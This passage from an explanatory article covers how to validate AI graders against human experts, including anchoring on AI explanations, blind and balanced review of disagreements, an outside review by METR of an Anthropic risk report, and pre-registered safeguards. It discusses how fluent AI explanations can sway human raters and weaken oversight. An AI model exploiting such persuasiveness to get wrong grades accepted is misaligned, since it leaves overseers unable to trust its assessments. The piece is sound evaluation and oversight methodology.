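The AI had a larger effect on the reference grades. One researcher set them after reading the experts' blind scores, the experts' discussion and the AI's comments. Dong and colleagues also tested a second version of the grader, built on a GPT model, whose comments had played no part in setting those grades.

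| Compared with | Average error, Gemini version | Average error, GPT version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' blind scores, combined | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Reference set with the Gemini version's comments | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The two versions are equally good when judged against the blind scores, and about as good as the median expert (0.87). The version whose comments the researcher had read is far better when judged against the other reference. Its comments may have pointed out real problems that the experts had missed, but a persuasive mistake would have moved that reference in the same direction. Dong and colleagues sensibly treat the comparison with the blind scores as the main one.

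Other evidence comes mostly from crowdworkers. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check the accuracy of AI-written sentences with ten kinds of AI help. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. This stopped helping once they had more practice. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that crowdworkers anchored on AI suggestions, but it leaves open whether specialists would do so less. Experts probably resist this influence better in their own field, but the planted errors suggest that a team shouldn't count on it.

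*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that errors compound when a team uses judgments influenced in this way to train or calibrate the next grader. It proposes instead that experts decide what information a good answer must contain, and that the AI check only whether each answer contains it.

### Why fluent reasons are persuasive

A language model can write a clear, confident explanation for a wrong grade as easily as for a right one. People usually need some effort and understanding to write a detailed explanation, so readers have learned to treat one as a sign of both. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation may always defer to the AI.

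Seeing the AI grader's reasons also affects what an expert checks. Suppose an answer recommends ibuprofen for back pain, and the grader gives it 5 out of 5 because it states a safe dose, suggests taking the tablets with food and advises seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. An expert can confirm all three points and agree with the grade without noticing that the answer has no warning about kidney disease. An expert who graded without seeing the AI's assessment would have started from what a good answer needs, and would have been more likely to notice that the warning was missing.

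A team can measure this effect directly. The team takes items that experts have already graded blind and has the model write one argument for a pass and another for a fail. It then shows each argument to a different group of experts. If 80% of one group accept the pass and 70% of the other accept the fail, many of these experts would accept either grade, so their approval is weak evidence of which one is right.

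### When the expert is the one who is wrong

Experts sometimes miss errors that the AI catches, so it would be just as mistaken to treat every disagreement as the AI's fault. The narrator of one *EduPanel* video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, said that DNA is copied during prophase I. Cells copy their DNA before the division starts. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI grader caught the error. Dong and colleagues found up to 16 cases in which the AI may have noticed something the experts missed, though some could be ordinary differences of opinion.

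A team that never reviews disagreements could therefore reject a grader that is better than its experts. The team does need to review them, but in a way that can show the grader was wrong as well as right.

A fair review mixes the disagreements between the AI and the experts with a random sample of their agreements. New experts grade these items without seeing any earlier grade or knowing which items were disputed. If they need to see arguments, they should get one for each possible grade on every item, all written in the same style, so that nothing reveals which grade the AI gave.

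Suppose the AI grader and the experts agree on 300 of 400 pass-or-fail answers, which is again 75%. Reviewers regrade all 100 disagreements and 60 of the agreements.

| | Answers | Reviewers' verdict | Estimated number the AI got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 100 | AI right on 50, experts right on 50 | 50 |
| Agreements | 300 | Both wrong on 6 of the 60 reviewed (10%) | 270 |
| Total | 400 | | 320 (80%) |

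Reviewing only the disagreements would have given an estimate of 87.5%. The fair estimate is 80% for both the AI and the original experts, who also got 270 + 50 answers right. Because the sample of 60 is small, the AI's true accuracy could plausibly be from 72% to 84%, even before allowing for other sources of error.

All this assumes the reviewers are right. The FDA's guidance requires the deciding test to be a reference standard, because another fallible test can't establish which result is correct. For an AI grader, that means giving the reviewers more than the original experts had, such as more time, access to sources, and a second reviewer for hard cases.

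### Judgments that later events won't correct

A team that overrates its weather model will find out within days, but a team may never find out that its grader overrates the safety of an AI system or the importance of a research result. A dangerous system can go years without causing a disaster, and a field may take a decade to decide which results mattered. So somebody has to check the team's argument that its grader is good enough.

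A review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, shows what an outside reader can add, though it isn't about AI graders. Published in May 2026, it examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development.

METR concluded that the section didn't adequately support this. Part of the evidence was a survey about the use of the model, and METR thought its results gave little information about the overall risk because of the small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

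METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report.

People who already believe a conclusion find it hard to judge separately whether their evidence establishes it. They are unlikely to recheck a survey that came out as they expected, and counting a missing answer as a "no" is an error that is easy to miss when everybody expects a "no". METR could find that error because Anthropic shared material that wasn't public. METR also published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the outside check changed.

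### Safeguards, in the order a team needs them

1. Write down the pass mark before grading starts. It should name the statistic, the matched human baseline, the non-inferiority margin, the treatment of ties and "cannot assess", and the grounds for dropping an item. If there are two experts, it should also say whether the grader has to pass with each of them or only on average.

2. Set aside held-out items and open them once. The team can rewrite the prompt as often as it likes on other items. If the grader fails on the held-out set and the team revises it, the next attempt needs new items. A grader with a 10% chance of passing by luck has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts.

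3. Record every version tried, including the ones that failed. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the set-up in advance and reporting every combination tested. The record also helps readers judge the winner. If 20 prompts scored between 67% and 83% on 100 items, that is about the spread that luck alone would produce.

4. Keep the experts blind until they have recorded their grades. They can look at the AI's grades and reasons afterwards, as in Patel and colleagues' study, but the team should store their later opinions separately and calculate agreement from the first ones.

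5. Give the material to an outside checker who doesn't need the grader to pass. This person should get the individual grades, the list of dropped items and the record of versions, and ideally should be the one who opens the held-out set. A colleague from another team is much better than nobody, though a colleague may find it hard to deliver bad news shortly before a launch.

6. State in advance what result would end the use of the grader. Suppose a team accepts a grader that misses 5% of serious failures, and experts continue to find failures by reading random answers. The team could agree to stop using the grader if it misses seven or more of the next 60. A grader that still misses 5% would have only a 3% chance of being withdrawn by mistake, while one whose miss rate had risen to 20% would have a 97% chance of being caught. The rule should also name the person who will switch the grader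 off, and what will replace it, because a team with no alternative will be tempted to explain the seventh miss away.
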